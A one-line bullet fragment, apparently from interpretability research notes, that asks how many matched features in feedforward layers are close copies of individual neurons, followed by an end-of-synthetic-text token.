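- For feedforward layers, how many of the matched features are close copies of neurons.
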